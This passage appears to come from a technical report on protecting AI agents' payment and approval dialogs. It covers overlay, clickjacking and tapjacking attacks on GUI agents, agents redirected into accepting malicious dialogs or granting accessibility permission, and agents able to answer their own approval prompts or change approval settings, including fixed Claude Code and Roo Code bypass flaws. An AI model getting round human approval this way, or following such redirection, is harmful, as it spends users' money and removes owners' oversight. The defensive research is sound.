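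The best available figures come from screenshots in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent performing 100 desktop tasks with no attacker. The screen changed significantly between the agent's screenshot and its action in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of the actions that had a target. Stopping the agent after any visible change would therefore interrupt about one step in six, usually unnecessarily.

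The software should watch more than the target. A ticket's price may appear far from the purchase button, and a check of the button alone would miss the rise to 700 dollars.

Su and colleagues also ran agents on 49 web tasks with changing pages, such as live dashboards and games. One method they tried, proposed in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, compares screenshots before each click. This check had caused no needless stops in 30 harmless desktop trials, but on the web tasks, agents completed 33.3% with it and 39.5% without it. Most of the loss came from live dashboards and short-lived notifications, where the check could not distinguish a routine refresh from a change that affected the click.

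The overall drop may be partly noise. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the unprotected agent in their own software and ran it separately, it also completed 33.3% of the tasks. The dashboard result is more persuasive because completion fell from 70.4% to 51.9% and the explanation fits the method, but there were only nine dashboard tasks.

The NightWatch system tries to judge whether a change to the page matters before the agent clicks. A small model looks at the screen before and after the change and answers fixed questions, such as whether the target is still there, whether something covers it and whether its text has changed. If the model is at least 80% confident that the click is no longer valid, NightWatch cancels it and the agent decides again. The agent completed 44.2% of the web tasks with NightWatch. When a smaller model was used as the agent, it completed 34.7% with or without NightWatch.

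When Su and colleagues turned off NightWatch's cancelling of outdated clicks, the share of clicks and other targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. But the questions are general and do not include whether a price is still within the user's limit. NightWatch also cancels at most two actions per step, so that a constantly changing page cannot hold up the agent. In a payment flow, the agent should instead stop and ask the user if the page keeps changing.

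A check can also refuse clicks because of a bug. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, a user reported that Cursor's browser tool rejected every click as out of date, even on an unchanging page with a single button, though typing still worked. Users who run into such a bug have good reason to turn the check off, so developers should test it on pages that don't change as well as pages that do.

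### Updating the click instead of stopping

The software can correct the agent's action for some page changes without stopping it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested this on pages they built. In one, a banner moved a button two seconds after the page appeared. The agent missed in all 100 trials when it clicked the button's original position, and succeeded in all 100 when the software looked up the new position just before clicking. Replacing an expired code with the current one also raised success from 0 to 100 out of 100 trials.

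Running the model again on a fresh screenshot added as much as 6.1 seconds in these tests, whereas a correction typically took about a thousandth of a second. The delay sometimes made the agent miss. When the target moved slowly, the original click still succeeded in all 100 trials, but an agent that ran the model again missed every time because the target had moved too far by then. Running the model again worked well when the page changed once and then stayed still.

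Chen and Wang wrote the corrections specifically for each task, so the results do not show that software can correct clicks on any website. In one task, a trading signal reversed while the agent was planning. Changing the click position did not help, because the agent had to choose a different action.

A confirmation flow can use the same distinction. If the approved button has only moved, the software can click it in its new position without asking the approver again. It needs a new approval if the price, item or seller has changed in a way the original approval does not allow.

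Using different checks for browsing and buying could also reduce needless stops. For ordinary browsing, the software can click by element and check that nothing covers it. On the page where it completes the purchase, it can compare the approved values with those on the page and ignore changes in adverts and recommendations. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would work only if the software found the right values on each shop's page.

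### When a person has approved the purchase

The page monitor compares the page with the agent's latest observation, not with what the user approved. Suppose the user approves one plane ticket at up to 600 dollars, and the price then rises to 700. The monitor cancels the click, but the agent captures the page again, and the monitor starts a new record with the price at 700 dollars. If nothing else changes, the next click passes even though the price exceeds the user's limit. The software therefore has to keep the 600-dollar limit in the approval record and check the price against it at every attempt.

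Even this check can use only the values that the browser displays. In DynWeb's ticket case, clicking the purchase button opens a second page that does not show the latest price. If the price rises while the agent is on that page, neither a monitor nor a comparison with the approval record can detect the change. Only the shop's server has the final price, so it has to enforce the price limit when it accepts the order.

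| Approved value | What the browser can check | What the server must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Total price, including fees and currency | The total last shown was within the limit | Refuse the order if the final total is above the limit |
| Item, date and quantity | The basket showed the approved ticket | Sell exactly that ticket, with no substitute |
| Availability | The page showed at least one left | Confirm and reserve the ticket in the same step as the sale |
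| Seller and delivery details | The page showed the approved details | Use the details in this order, even if a saved default has changed |
| Expiry of a code or price offer | The countdown had not ended | Use its own clock and reject anything late |
| Number of purchases | The agent clicked once | Recognise a repeated order and charge only once |

The order has to include these values so the server can check them. If the agent only clicks "Buy", the server sells whatever is in the basket at the current price. A better request would identify the ticket and set a maximum price of 600 dollars. Servers already do this kind of check when they reject an expired login code, even if the agent is working from old information.

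*Atomicity for Agents* proposes a similar arrangement for the browser. The agent would submit a click with a condition, such as the button's identity or a fingerprint of the relevant parts of the page. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and would otherwise return an error so the agent could look again. This would close the 0.13-second window, but it could not reveal a price that exists only on the server.

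The paper also suggests having a model judge the result after each action. This requires another model call and could catch a click that opened the wrong article, but for a purchase, the check would come after the shop had charged the card.

If a shop's ordering system does not accept a price limit, the user can set one with a virtual card, which some banks issue with a spending limit. A card capped at 600 dollars would normally block a 700-dollar charge, but it would not prevent the agent from buying the wrong ticket for 550 dollars. To prevent that, the flow could stop at the final page and have the user check the order and press the button, provided that the page shows the current price.

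Server checks also work only if the shop is honest. The attacker in *Atomicity for Agents* controls the website, so they could promise to respect the limit and then ignore it. In that case, the bank or card company has to check the amount and the payee against what the user approved. The European rules on dynamic linking already require this for the payments they cover.

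## Protecting dialogs and clicks from overlays

A page monitor records changes inside one web page, so it misses a window that another program opens in front of the browser. Such an overlay can hide or disguise a dialog so that a person presses "Approve" without knowing it. An agent may also choose the right place to click from its last screenshot, then hit an overlay that has opened since. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, by Wenpeng Xu, points out that a person watches the screen continuously, so the disguise has to be convincing. Even a crude window can fool an agent if it opens between two screenshots, because the agent sees only still images.

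### Disguised clicks in the browser

Clickjacking is UI redress on the web. According to Chrome for Developers' *Mitigate clickjacking with XFO or CSP*, the attacker typically uses a frame, an area of a page that displays another page, to embed part or all of a trusted site in a malicious one.

Suppose the owner in the running example approves payments on a web page. A malicious site could load that page in a transparent frame and line up its own "Next" button with the invisible "Approve" button. If the owner is already logged in, a click on "Next" approves the payment. The malicious site needs the owner's click because browsers prevent it from reading the approval page or pressing the button itself.

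Developers can forbid framing of the approval page with either the X-Frame-Options header or the newer frame-ancestors rule, which offers more options. According to MDN's *X-Frame-Options header*, the header has worked across browsers since July 2015. Neither protection is on by default, so a page sent without either can be framed.

G5 Cybersecurity's *OWASP Cheat Sheet* lists two further defences. A site can mark its login cookie so that the browser doesn't send it when another site frames the page. The hidden approval page loads as if nobody had logged in, so its button does nothing useful. A site can also include a script that tries to stop the page from loading in a frame. The script is the weakest of these measures because the framing page can sometimes prevent it from running.

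None of these defenses stops DoubleClickjacking, which the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed in December 2024 (InstaTunnel, *DoubleClickjacking*, 2025). A malicious site asks the user to double-click on a window. The first click closes that window, and the second lands on a real approval page underneath. The approval page is not in a frame, so the framing rules do not apply, and the browser sends the login cookie as usual. Disabling "Approve" for the first second after the page comes to the front would help, because the second half of a double-click could not press it.

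### Consent pages and dialogs for agents

Some Model Context Protocol servers connect an agent to the user's account at another company and must first ask the user for consent. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the consent page to name the program that is asking, list the access it wants, show the address that will receive the access token, and block framing. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* sends both instructions that block framing. On this page the user approves a connection, not each later action, but a page for approving payments can use the same instructions.

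Framing rules don't protect a dialog that is part of someone else's page. Some browser extensions, including password managers, insert their menus and buttons into the page the user is visiting. BlackCloak's *The Invisible Threat* (2025) explains that a script on a malicious page can position such a button invisibly under a fake cookie notice. An agent that runs as an extension and inserts its approval dialog into the page would have the same weakness. It should open the dialog in a separate window, which the page cannot restyle or move.

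An attacker can also imitate an agent's interface. SquareX, a browser security company, built an extension that displays a copy of an AI browser's sidebar. CyberInsider's *New AI sidebar spoofing attack impacts Comet and Atlas browsers* reports that SquareX demonstrated it on Comet and that the method might also work on Brave, Edge and OpenAI's Atlas. In one demonstration, a user asked how to install a program, and the fake sidebar gave plausible steps but replaced the real command with a malicious one.

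That is the nearest well-documented case to an overlay on an agent's approval dialog. Reports of an attacker covering or disguising a real approval dialog are hard to find. VulDB lists the OpenClaw truncation fault described earlier as clickjacking, although it involved no overlay. The shortage of cases is weak evidence of safety, since attackers have had easier ways to mislead an approver, such as a link with a harmless name.

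### Disguised taps on phones

The equivalent on phones is tapjacking. Google's Android Developers documentation distinguishes two forms. In full occlusion, an overlay covers the button. In partial occlusion, the overlay leaves the button visible but covers something else, such as the account number, with false information, so the owner deliberately presses the real "Approve" button after being misled.

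"Cloak and Dagger", research from 2017, showed that a malicious app could use overlays to trick people into granting it accessibility permission, and then needed no further taps from the user. Android has closed several routes to such attacks. An app now needs the user's explicit permission to draw over other apps. Android 11 and 12 also closed a loophole that let malicious apps launch toasts (brief pop-up messages) from the background and restyle them to cover other content on the screen.

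*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither an overlay nor any permission. A malicious app opens a screen from another app, using an opening animation that keeps the new screen transparent. The new screen is in front and receives the taps, but the user still sees the malicious app. Defences that look for overlays miss the attack because nothing covers the screen that receives the taps.

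TU Wien Informatics' *TapTrap!* (2025) describes an attack that Beer and colleagues disguised as a game in which players tapped small bugs. The game could place each bug where it needed a tap on an invisible screen, and it obtained permissions such as camera access. All 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of the attack. The researchers also analysed 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable, but none was using the technique against its users.

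Chrome, Firefox and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had fixed the problem by July 2025. Android appears to have followed in December, when the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) listed fixes for CVE-2025-48621 and CVE-2025-48639 in versions 13 to 16. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48621* describes tapjacking made possible by an insecure default, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* describes users unknowingly granting permissions to an app. Both records place the fault in code that handles transitions between screens, which fits TapTrap, although neither names it. Phones that no longer get updates from their manufacturer may never receive the fix.

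Related flaws continue to appear. *CVE-2025-48634* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes another tapjacking flaw in Android 14 to 16, caused by a missing permission check in the window-management software. GCVE's *GHSA-WC2C-7F6V-VHF3* (2026) records a clickjacking flaw in the part of Firefox for Android that supports extensions, fixed in Firefox 153.

### What an Android dialog can refuse

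An app can protect its own approval dialog in several ways, but most of them require the developer to turn them on.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System default since Android 12 | Blocks taps that pass through another app's untrusted overlay | An overlay that hides text and leaves the button free |
| Touch filter on the button | Discards taps that pass through an overlay, on older versions too | The same |
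| Check for partial cover | Lets the app discard a tap if something covers any part of its window | A transparent screen with nothing on top of it, as in TapTrap |
| Hiding overlays, since Android 12 | Removes other apps' overlays while the dialog is open | The same, and older phones |

The system default comes from the documentation of Ostorlab, a mobile security company, and the other three from Android Developers. According to Google's guidance, Android has no default protection against partial occlusion, so an app that sets only the touch filter would accept the owner's approval while an overlay hid the account number.

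A payment dialog should probably hide overlays where the phone supports it and reject taps if anything still covers part of the window. Codename One, a maker of app development tools, points out that the app has to declare a permission before it can hide overlays. Rejecting taps will sometimes inconvenience people who use harmless overlays, such as an app that dims the screen at night. A button that doesn't respond to taps looks broken, so the dialog should explain that another app is covering it.

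Google's guidance also covers the "activity sandwich", in which a malicious app opens a screen from the victim's app and then places one of its own on top. A developer can make this harder by preventing other apps from opening the approval screen directly. According to Codename One, an iPhone app cannot draw a window over another app, so developers have no overlay setting to misconfigure.

Since Android 16, a developer can also mark a screen as sensitive, which stops most apps with accessibility permission from reading it or pressing its buttons. This protection matters more against software that openly presses "Approve", which the next section covers.

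### The Windows secure desktop

Windows shows some of its own approval dialogs on the secure desktop, where only trusted system software can draw or send input. By default, it dims the screen and switches to this desktop when a program requests administrator rights, so an ordinary program cannot cover the dialog or press "Yes".

The user can turn this feature off, and the request then appears among ordinary windows. A malicious program can also draw an imitation of the dimmed screen. Microsoft's documentation explains that pressing "Yes" on an imitation gives the program no new rights, but a user who types a password into it gives the password away. An imitation is therefore more dangerous on computers that ask for a password than on those that ask only for a click.

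The secure desktop comes close to a trusted path, but it is of little use in an agent's confirmation flow. Windows does not let ordinary programs show their own dialogs there, and Windows' own request identifies a program and its publisher, with no room for payment details such as the amount and recipient. A developer could have Windows show this request before the payment software starts. The owner would then know that the request was genuine, but not which payment the software was about to make, so Weng's second condition would fail.

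### Windows that open after the agent's screenshot

Better dialogs do not protect an agent that clicks on the wrong window. Xu's desktop study measured the observation-to-action gap, the time between an agent's last look at the screen and its next action. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, on an Ubuntu Linux computer. The gap ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, with a mean of 6.51. Because the study covered only ten tasks and the gaps varied widely, the true mean could be anywhere from about 4 to 9 seconds. Even the shortest gap is long enough for a program to open a window, which can take only a few hundredths of a second.

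Xu then tested three kinds of attack, each of which began one second after the agent's screenshot:

- **Overlay window.** A new window opened as a banner in the corner, a warning box in the middle or a cover for the whole screen.
- **Raised window.** A window that had been hidden in advance came to the front on a checkout page. It covered the "Place Order" button with a red box that read like confirmation of a 9,999-dollar transfer.
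- **Transparent page layer.** An invisible layer inside the checkout page caught the click and sent the order form to the attacker's address.

The table gives the share of trials in which the attack caught the agent's click, with 45 trials for each combination.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Raised window | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
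| Transparent page layer | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The corner banner and the warning box caught none of Claude's clicks in 90 trials. The banner was far from the button. The warning box covered the target, but in most trials Claude reported that it could not proceed and did not click. An attacker could still use the box to block a task.

Claude's 66.7% for full-screen overlays may reflect the tasks more than Claude's caution. It is 30 of 45 trials, the same number as in two of the three tasks, which had 15 trials each. One task was to run a terminal command, so perhaps Claude typed in that task and never clicked. The paper does not break the result down by task.

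### Why one model scored zero

Qwen3.6-plus clicked just below the raised window, but it did not detect the window or decline to click. Xu had placed the window between 215 and 295 pixels from the top of the screen, around the point where Claude usually clicked, at 247. Qwen clicked between about 300 and 316. GPT-4o clicked between about 290 and 350, so only some of its clicks landed inside the window.

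Xu expects that an attacker who learned where a model clicks could move the window there and succeed almost every time. The study did not test this, but the other two rows of the table support it, because the full-screen overlay and the transparent layer could catch a click anywhere on the page and both caught Qwen in every trial. Xu also did not report whether Qwen's clicks would have hit the real "Place Order" button. If they would have missed it too, the 0% reflects Qwen's poor aim.

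In a smaller pilot, Xu could not cover the dock, the strip of program icons at the edge of the Ubuntu desktop. The compositor, the software that assembles the screen image, always draws the dock above ordinary windows. A desktop system could in principle protect approval dialogs the same way.

### Comparing the screen just before the click

Xu's defence, Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), takes a new screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the one the agent used. It cancels the click if any of three checks fails:

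1. **Pixels near the click.** PUSV compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point in the two screenshots. It uses a standard measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1, and cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
2. **The rest of the screen.** It counts the pixels outside that square whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. It cancels the click if they make up more than 0.2% of the area.
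3. **The list of windows.** It asks the operating system which windows are open and cancels the click if a new one has a title containing a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning".

PUSV's checks add less than 0.1 seconds to each click. With Claude, they stopped the attack in all 180 trials of the overlay and raised windows. Half of those trials used the corner banner or the warning box, which had not caught a click even without the defence. The other 90, which used full-screen overlays and raised windows, are a better test of PUSV. It did nearly as well with the other models, missing only one full-screen overlay with Qwen. In that trial the agent took 35.2 seconds to act, and the overlay had closed itself after 30.

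The first two checks were sufficient. The comparison near the click caught every raised window, the comparison of the rest of the screen caught every banner and warning box, and together they caught every full-screen overlay. The window list caught nothing they had missed. It could not detect the raised windows because they were on the list before the attack began. It also relies on words in the window title, which the attacker chooses.

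PUSV stopped only 1 of 45 trials with the transparent page layer. The layer changes no pixels, so a more sensitive threshold would not help. In the one trial it stopped, a browser animation happened to change 0.4% of the screen. Xu acknowledges that this could happen with no attacker present, so the stop was a false alarm.

Any defence that only compares screenshots has this blind spot. Xu suggests adding a fingerprint of the page's structure but did not build one. The page monitor from the previous section monitors the structure directly and would complement PUSV, since each detects changes the other cannot. Nobody has reported testing the two together.

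PUSV raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that is a small number for such a sensitive test. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.2% of the area outside the square is about 4,100 pixels, or a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. A new chat message can easily change more than that. Su and colleagues' trials of the same method on changing web pages are probably a better guide to how it performs on a busy screen.

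Raising the thresholds to reduce false alarms would have a drawback. Some raised windows scored as high as 0.89 and harmless changes scored at least 0.97, so the 0.92 limit sits in a fairly narrow gap, although Xu describes the margin between attacks and the limit as comfortable.

The timing of the attacks also favoured the defence. Each began one second after the agent's screenshot, long before PUSV took its own. The comparison would not detect a window that opened between PUSV's screenshot and the click, and the study did not test this case.

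### What an overlay adds for an attacker already on the computer

Xu assumes that the attacker's program already runs in the same desktop session as the agent, with the user's ordinary rights. Xu also assumes that the program cannot change the agent's code, instructions or connection to the language model, but an ordinary desktop does not guarantee this. If the agent is installed under the user's account, a program with the user's rights can usually edit the agent's files. It can also read the user's documents. On the kind of Linux desktop Xu tested, it can generate its own clicks too (covered in the next section), so it could press "Place Order" without waiting for an agent.

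The raised-window test shows that an overlay may add little to what an attacker can already do. The agent clicked in a window that belonged to the attacker, and Xu counted a success when that window registered the click. No money moved, and the attacker's program detected only that someone had clicked. To make the 9,999-dollar transfer, the program would still have needed access to a bank account, and with that access it would not have needed the click. The immediate harm was that the agent reported that the order had gone through when it had not.

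The transparent layer had a greater effect, because the order form reached the attacker's address. But a program that can insert a layer into a page can normally also read the form, and could send the contents itself.

An overlay is much more useful to an attacker who can draw on the screen but cannot press other programs' buttons. For example, a malicious website cannot press the buttons on the owner's approval page, and a malicious phone app cannot press those in a banking app. On a desktop, Windows stops ordinary programs from sending clicks to a program running with administrator rights, so an attacker might instead disguise that program's window and wait for the user or the agent to click it.

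Overlays can also hide who is responsible for an action. After an overlay attack, the agent's log shows a normal click following a normal request. The owner may then blame the agent, and a bank may treat a disputed payment as one the owner authorised.

The most effective protection for a desktop agent is to keep other software out of its session. The agent can work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the browser and the programs the task needs, with no extra browser extensions. Unrelated programs then can't cover the agent's target with a window, read the agent's files, or click on its behalf. Malicious web pages can still reach the agent, so the page monitor and the server's checks are still necessary.

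Comparing screenshots takes a tenth of a second and is still worthwhile in such a session, because windows also open by accident. If an update notice appears over the bank's "Confirm" button, the comparison cancels the click, and the agent can look at the screen again before it tries to send the 480 euros.

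## Keeping automation software from answering the dialog

A program that can generate clicks doesn't need an overlay, because it can press "Approve" itself. If the dialog for the 480-euro payment appears on the phone or desktop that the agent operates, the agent can answer its own request, and malware with similar rights can answer it too.

### How software reads the screen and presses buttons

An Android accessibility service receives the accessibility tree, a structured list of what is on the screen, and can press the elements it finds there. According to *Not an A11y* (2026), the tree includes each element's text, position and state, and agent developers use it because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone.

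Other agents use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that lets a connected computer control a phone. The agent in *Imagine to Act* (2026) looks at a screenshot, chooses one action, such as a tap or a swipe, and sends it to the phone through ADB. On Windows, a program can call SendInput, which inserts keystrokes and clicks into the normal keyboard and mouse stream, as Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* explains. On a Mac, the user has to grant a program the Accessibility permission before it can click or type in other programs.

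Operating systems accept input generated by software as the user's because some people depend on software to enter it for them. Someone who cannot use a touchscreen may operate a phone by voice or with a single switch, and software turns each command into a tap. That person could not use a banking app that ignored those taps. The system can often determine which program sent a tap, but not whether a person decided on it.

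Google Project Zero (2026), a team of security researchers, describes how this conflict developed in Windows. Before Windows Vista, any program on the user's desktop could control any other program's windows. Vista gave each program an integrity level and stopped lower-level programs from pressing buttons in the windows of higher-level ones. That would have shut out screen readers, so Microsoft created an exemption for them. Windows starts an exempt program without a consent prompt because some users need that program to answer the prompt. The exemption has been a persistent weak point, and it accounted for five of the nine ways Project Zero found around Administrator Protection, a newer Windows security feature. Microsoft has fixed all nine.

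Windows integrity levels do little to protect an ordinary approval dialog. A program can use SendInput to send clicks and keystrokes to any program at the same level or lower, and the agent, its dialog and any malware the user has started normally share a level. Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system have no such levels, so any program in the session can click anywhere.

### Taps that reached a different app

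Yi Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents in *Mind the Gap*, a paper accepted at the CCS 2026 security conference that has the same main title as Lilienthal and Hong's. The 15 tasks included sending a text message, deleting files and buying something online. In each task, a malicious app with no sensitive permissions tried to make the agent do something that Android would not let the app do itself.

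Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that position when the tap arrives, and the agents did not check which app was there. In one example, an agent saw a notes app and decided to tap the button for a new note. A shopping app was in front by the time the tap arrived, so the tap landed on "Purchase". This can also happen by accident, as in an example from Qian and colleagues where a call comes in while the agent is planning and a tap meant to send a message answers the phone.

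The average gap between observation and action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Redirecting a single tap worked every time, and eight of the 15 tasks required only one redirected tap. Across all six agents, the attack succeeded in 80 of the 90 combinations of agent and task. In two of the other ten, the agent did not support the task.

Reading the accessibility tree did not protect the agents. Droidrun and AppAgent, for example, chose an element from the tree but then tapped the coordinates of its centre, so the tap went to whatever had replaced it. A rule that restricted the agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and returned directly to the malicious one, which could then repeat the attack. Qian and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

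They tested no defences, and every agent that allowed a choice of model used qwen3-vl-plus. A stronger model might recover better after a misdirected tap, but it could not prevent one, because the app changes after the model has looked at the screen.

### How agents answer confirmation dialogs

Some of the target apps asked for confirmation before a sensitive action, which gave the agent a chance to notice that something was wrong. Qian and colleagues tested this separately with a dialog that asked whether to delete all the selected files. The agents refused in 59 of 60 trials when the dialog was unrelated to the preceding screen, but accepted in 34 of 60 when the preceding screen supplied a plausible reason for deleting files.

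| Agent | Accepted an unrelated prompt | Accepted after a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The increase "from 0% to 100%" described in the paper's introduction is true only of AutoGLM, the most affected agent. Rates across agents ranged from 30% to 100%, and the overall rate was 57%. Each agent had ten trials, so the order of the agents in the middle of the table means little. AutoGLM also failed to uninstall an app, a task that required a confirmation too, so its 100% may not apply to other dialogs.

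The agents' logs show that they compared the dialog with their task and refused when the two did not fit. An attacker who controls the preceding screen can make them fit. An agent's own approval dialog always concerns its current task, so it would pass the same comparison without any attacker. The 59 refusals are therefore no reason to expect an agent to avoid clicking its own "Approve" button, though Qian and colleagues did not test that case.

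They also observed agents granting accessibility permission to the malicious app. Android makes this deliberately cumbersome, but once the relevant settings page was open, the agents often completed the remaining steps on their own. This finding may matter more in the long run, because an app with that permission can read the screen and press buttons without needing the agent again.

### Keeping an agent away from its own dialog

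Some vendors prevent their agents from operating the windows used to restrict them. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the coding agent Codex can click and type in Mac apps that the user has allowed, but it cannot operate terminal programs or Codex itself, because it could then bypass Codex's security policies. It also cannot log in as an administrator or approve the computer's own security and privacy prompts.

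Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude Code restricts what the agent can do on the user's computer. Claude Code asks its questions in a terminal window, which it leaves out of the screenshots it gives the model. The agent can click in terminals but not type, and it can only view browsers. The user has to approve each app in every session, and Claude Code hides the other apps while the agent works. The user can press Escape to stop the agent, and Claude Code intercepts the key so that injected text cannot use it to dismiss a dialog.

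These limits are part of the agent's own software, but the Mac permission that the software uses is much broader. A fault in the software could therefore expose the dialog again, and another program with the same permission does not have to follow the vendor's rules.

Other products deliberately let an agent answer prompts. Kilo's *Auto-Approving Actions* describes a coding tool in which one agent can manage other agents' sessions and answer their prompts. The user has to approve this ability explicitly the first time, even if a broad rule already allows everything else. That is a sensible minimum, but after that approval, the other sessions' questions may no longer reach a person. A flow that needs human consent for payments should not let an agent answer payment prompts.

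### Approval settings the agent can change

An agent that can change its approval settings can turn off prompts instead of answering them. In Codex, for example, one setting controls when the agent asks for approval, and OpenAI lists "never" as one of its values. Many coding agents keep such settings in ordinary files, which the agent may be able to edit and which can also come with a downloaded project.

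Claude Code had a fault of the second kind until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53. The program read its permission mode from settings files, including one supplied by the project, before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the folder. A malicious project could therefore choose a mode that skipped the question, according to OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File*. Anthropic relied on the same trust dialog when it rejected Wiz's report about symbolic links.

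Vulners' *CVE-2025-53536* describes a related fault in Roo Code, another coding agent. In versions before 3.22.6, an attacker who could send the agent instructions could make it rewrite the code editor's settings and so run a program, but only if the user had turned on automatic approval for writing files. A user who allows routine edits probably doesn't have the editor's configuration in mind, so a general permission to write files should exclude any file that controls approvals or starts programs.

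The software should decide whether to trust a project before reading any of the project's settings. It should store approval settings where the agent's account cannot write, and changing them should require more than a click, because an agent that operates the screen can also use a settings page. In Mistral's coding agent, an administrator can disable the mode that approves everything. Android's Advanced Protection, an optional mode with stricter security, requires a fingerprint, another biometric check or a PIN to turn it off, according to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*. These measures need not hinder people with disabilities if the settings page works with a screen reader and offers more than one way to authenticate.

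### Hiding the button from accessibility services

Developers can mark an Android screen as sensitive with one line of code. According to Google's *Enhancing Android security*, this blocks every accessibility service that is not declared as a tool for people with disabilities. Apps that use the touch filter against overlays get this protection automatically. Google presents it as an Android 16 feature, but Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property* dates the underlying setting to Android 14, so developers should test it on Android 14 and 15.

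Google Play rejects apps that falsely declare themselves accessibility tools, and Android's built-in malware scanner blocks them on the phone. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* requires that a tool's primary purpose be to support people with disabilities. A general voice assistant does not qualify, even if it helps some people with motor impairments, so someone who relies on one could not use it to approve a payment in a protected dialog.

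The declaration also does not distinguish a person's decisions from an agent's. Since 28 January 2026, Google Play has explicitly prohibited apps from using accessibility permission to plan and carry out actions on their own. One reason Google (2025) gave is that such apps can act without the user's knowledge or consent. Verified accessibility tools are exempt if the autonomous features serve their main purpose. An AI assistant for blind people may therefore both prepare a payment and press "Approve" in a dialog marked as sensitive. The protection fails for the people who most need the assistant, so their approval needs a step the assistant can't perform.

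When a user turns on Advanced Protection, Android 17 goes further by removing accessibility permission from every app that is not labelled as an accessibility tool, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). This also protects dialogs that developers never marked as sensitive. However, Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* points out that automation tools, launchers and customisation apps lose functions that depend on the permission.

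These restrictions apply only to accessibility services, so they don't cover an agent that taps through ADB. A phone that shows approval dialogs should therefore have debugging turned off.

Rejecting all software-generated input would be simpler, but it would lock out people who use voice or switch control. Android's source code, in a copy published by e Foundation, attaches a separate label to taps from declared accessibility tools so that those taps can still reach sensitive buttons. Even a complete ban might miss some generated input. The Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes a special role that lets an app pass on input as if it came from a connected physical device.

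Developers can also hide a dialog's text from every accessibility service. Guardsquare, a mobile security company, recommends such a technique only for content that people with accessibility needs don't have to use, which rules out a payment dialog. A blind approver hears the text in the accessibility tree and cannot check it against the screen. If the account number is visible but missing from the tree, only the blind approver faces a summary mismatch.

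### A fingerprint or a physical button

A generated tap cannot pass a fingerprint check or press a physical button. A PIN is weaker, because software that has learned it may be able to type it. These checks can show that a person was present, but not that they knew what they were approving. If the fingerprint request contains no payment details, the owner may think they are unlocking an app.

Android once had a stronger version called Protected Confirmation. According to Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, it was meant to make a "yes" reliable evidence that the user had seen the text, even if malware controlled the operating system. It needed dedicated hardware. The Android Open Source Project's *Accessibility* includes guidelines for a magnified view and for confirming by pressing a physical button twice.

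The prompt might not appear while an accessibility service was running. A screen reader is such a service, so a blind owner could have lost access to the most secure form of approval. The prompt was trustworthy because it was isolated from other software, but that isolation also makes it hard for a separate program to read the prompt aloud. Android has since deprecated the feature. According to a comment in the source code published by e Foundation, few device makers or developers had adopted it, and the suggested partial replacement is a cryptographic key that works only after the user authenticates. The key can show that the owner was present, but ordinary software still draws the text the owner reads.

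The Windows secure desktop creates a similar difficulty. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* says that the usual exemption for assistive software has no effect there, and that such software can work only if it starts on that desktop with system rights.

A reasonable compromise for an agent's payment dialog is to let screen readers read the text but require a fingerprint or an equivalent to answer it. The owner should be able to choose among several methods, since some people cannot use a fingerprint sensor or press a button twice in quick succession.

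### A separate session for the agent

If the agent works on a different desktop from the user, its clicks cannot reach a dialog on the user's desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which agents get their own standard account and a contained workspace, with limited access to what the user is doing. In the first preview, the workspace ran in a separate Windows session, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The user's screen reader or voice control keeps working because nothing has changed on the user's desktop, but malware there can still press the dialog's button.

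Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a similar design for phones. The assistant requests access to as many as six apps, and Android asks the user for permission in a system dialog. The apps then run on a separate virtual display, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps. The assistant can hand control back to the user for steps such as confirming a transaction. Only assistants preinstalled by the phone's maker can use the system, so it would not help the six agents in Qian and colleagues' study.

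Komsiyski's Android code change, *API for app launch on computer control sessions*, restricts the assistant to launching apps named at the start of the session. This should limit where a misdirected tap can land, though it could still land in the wrong one of those apps. For a payment, the session should include only the banking app and anything it needs.

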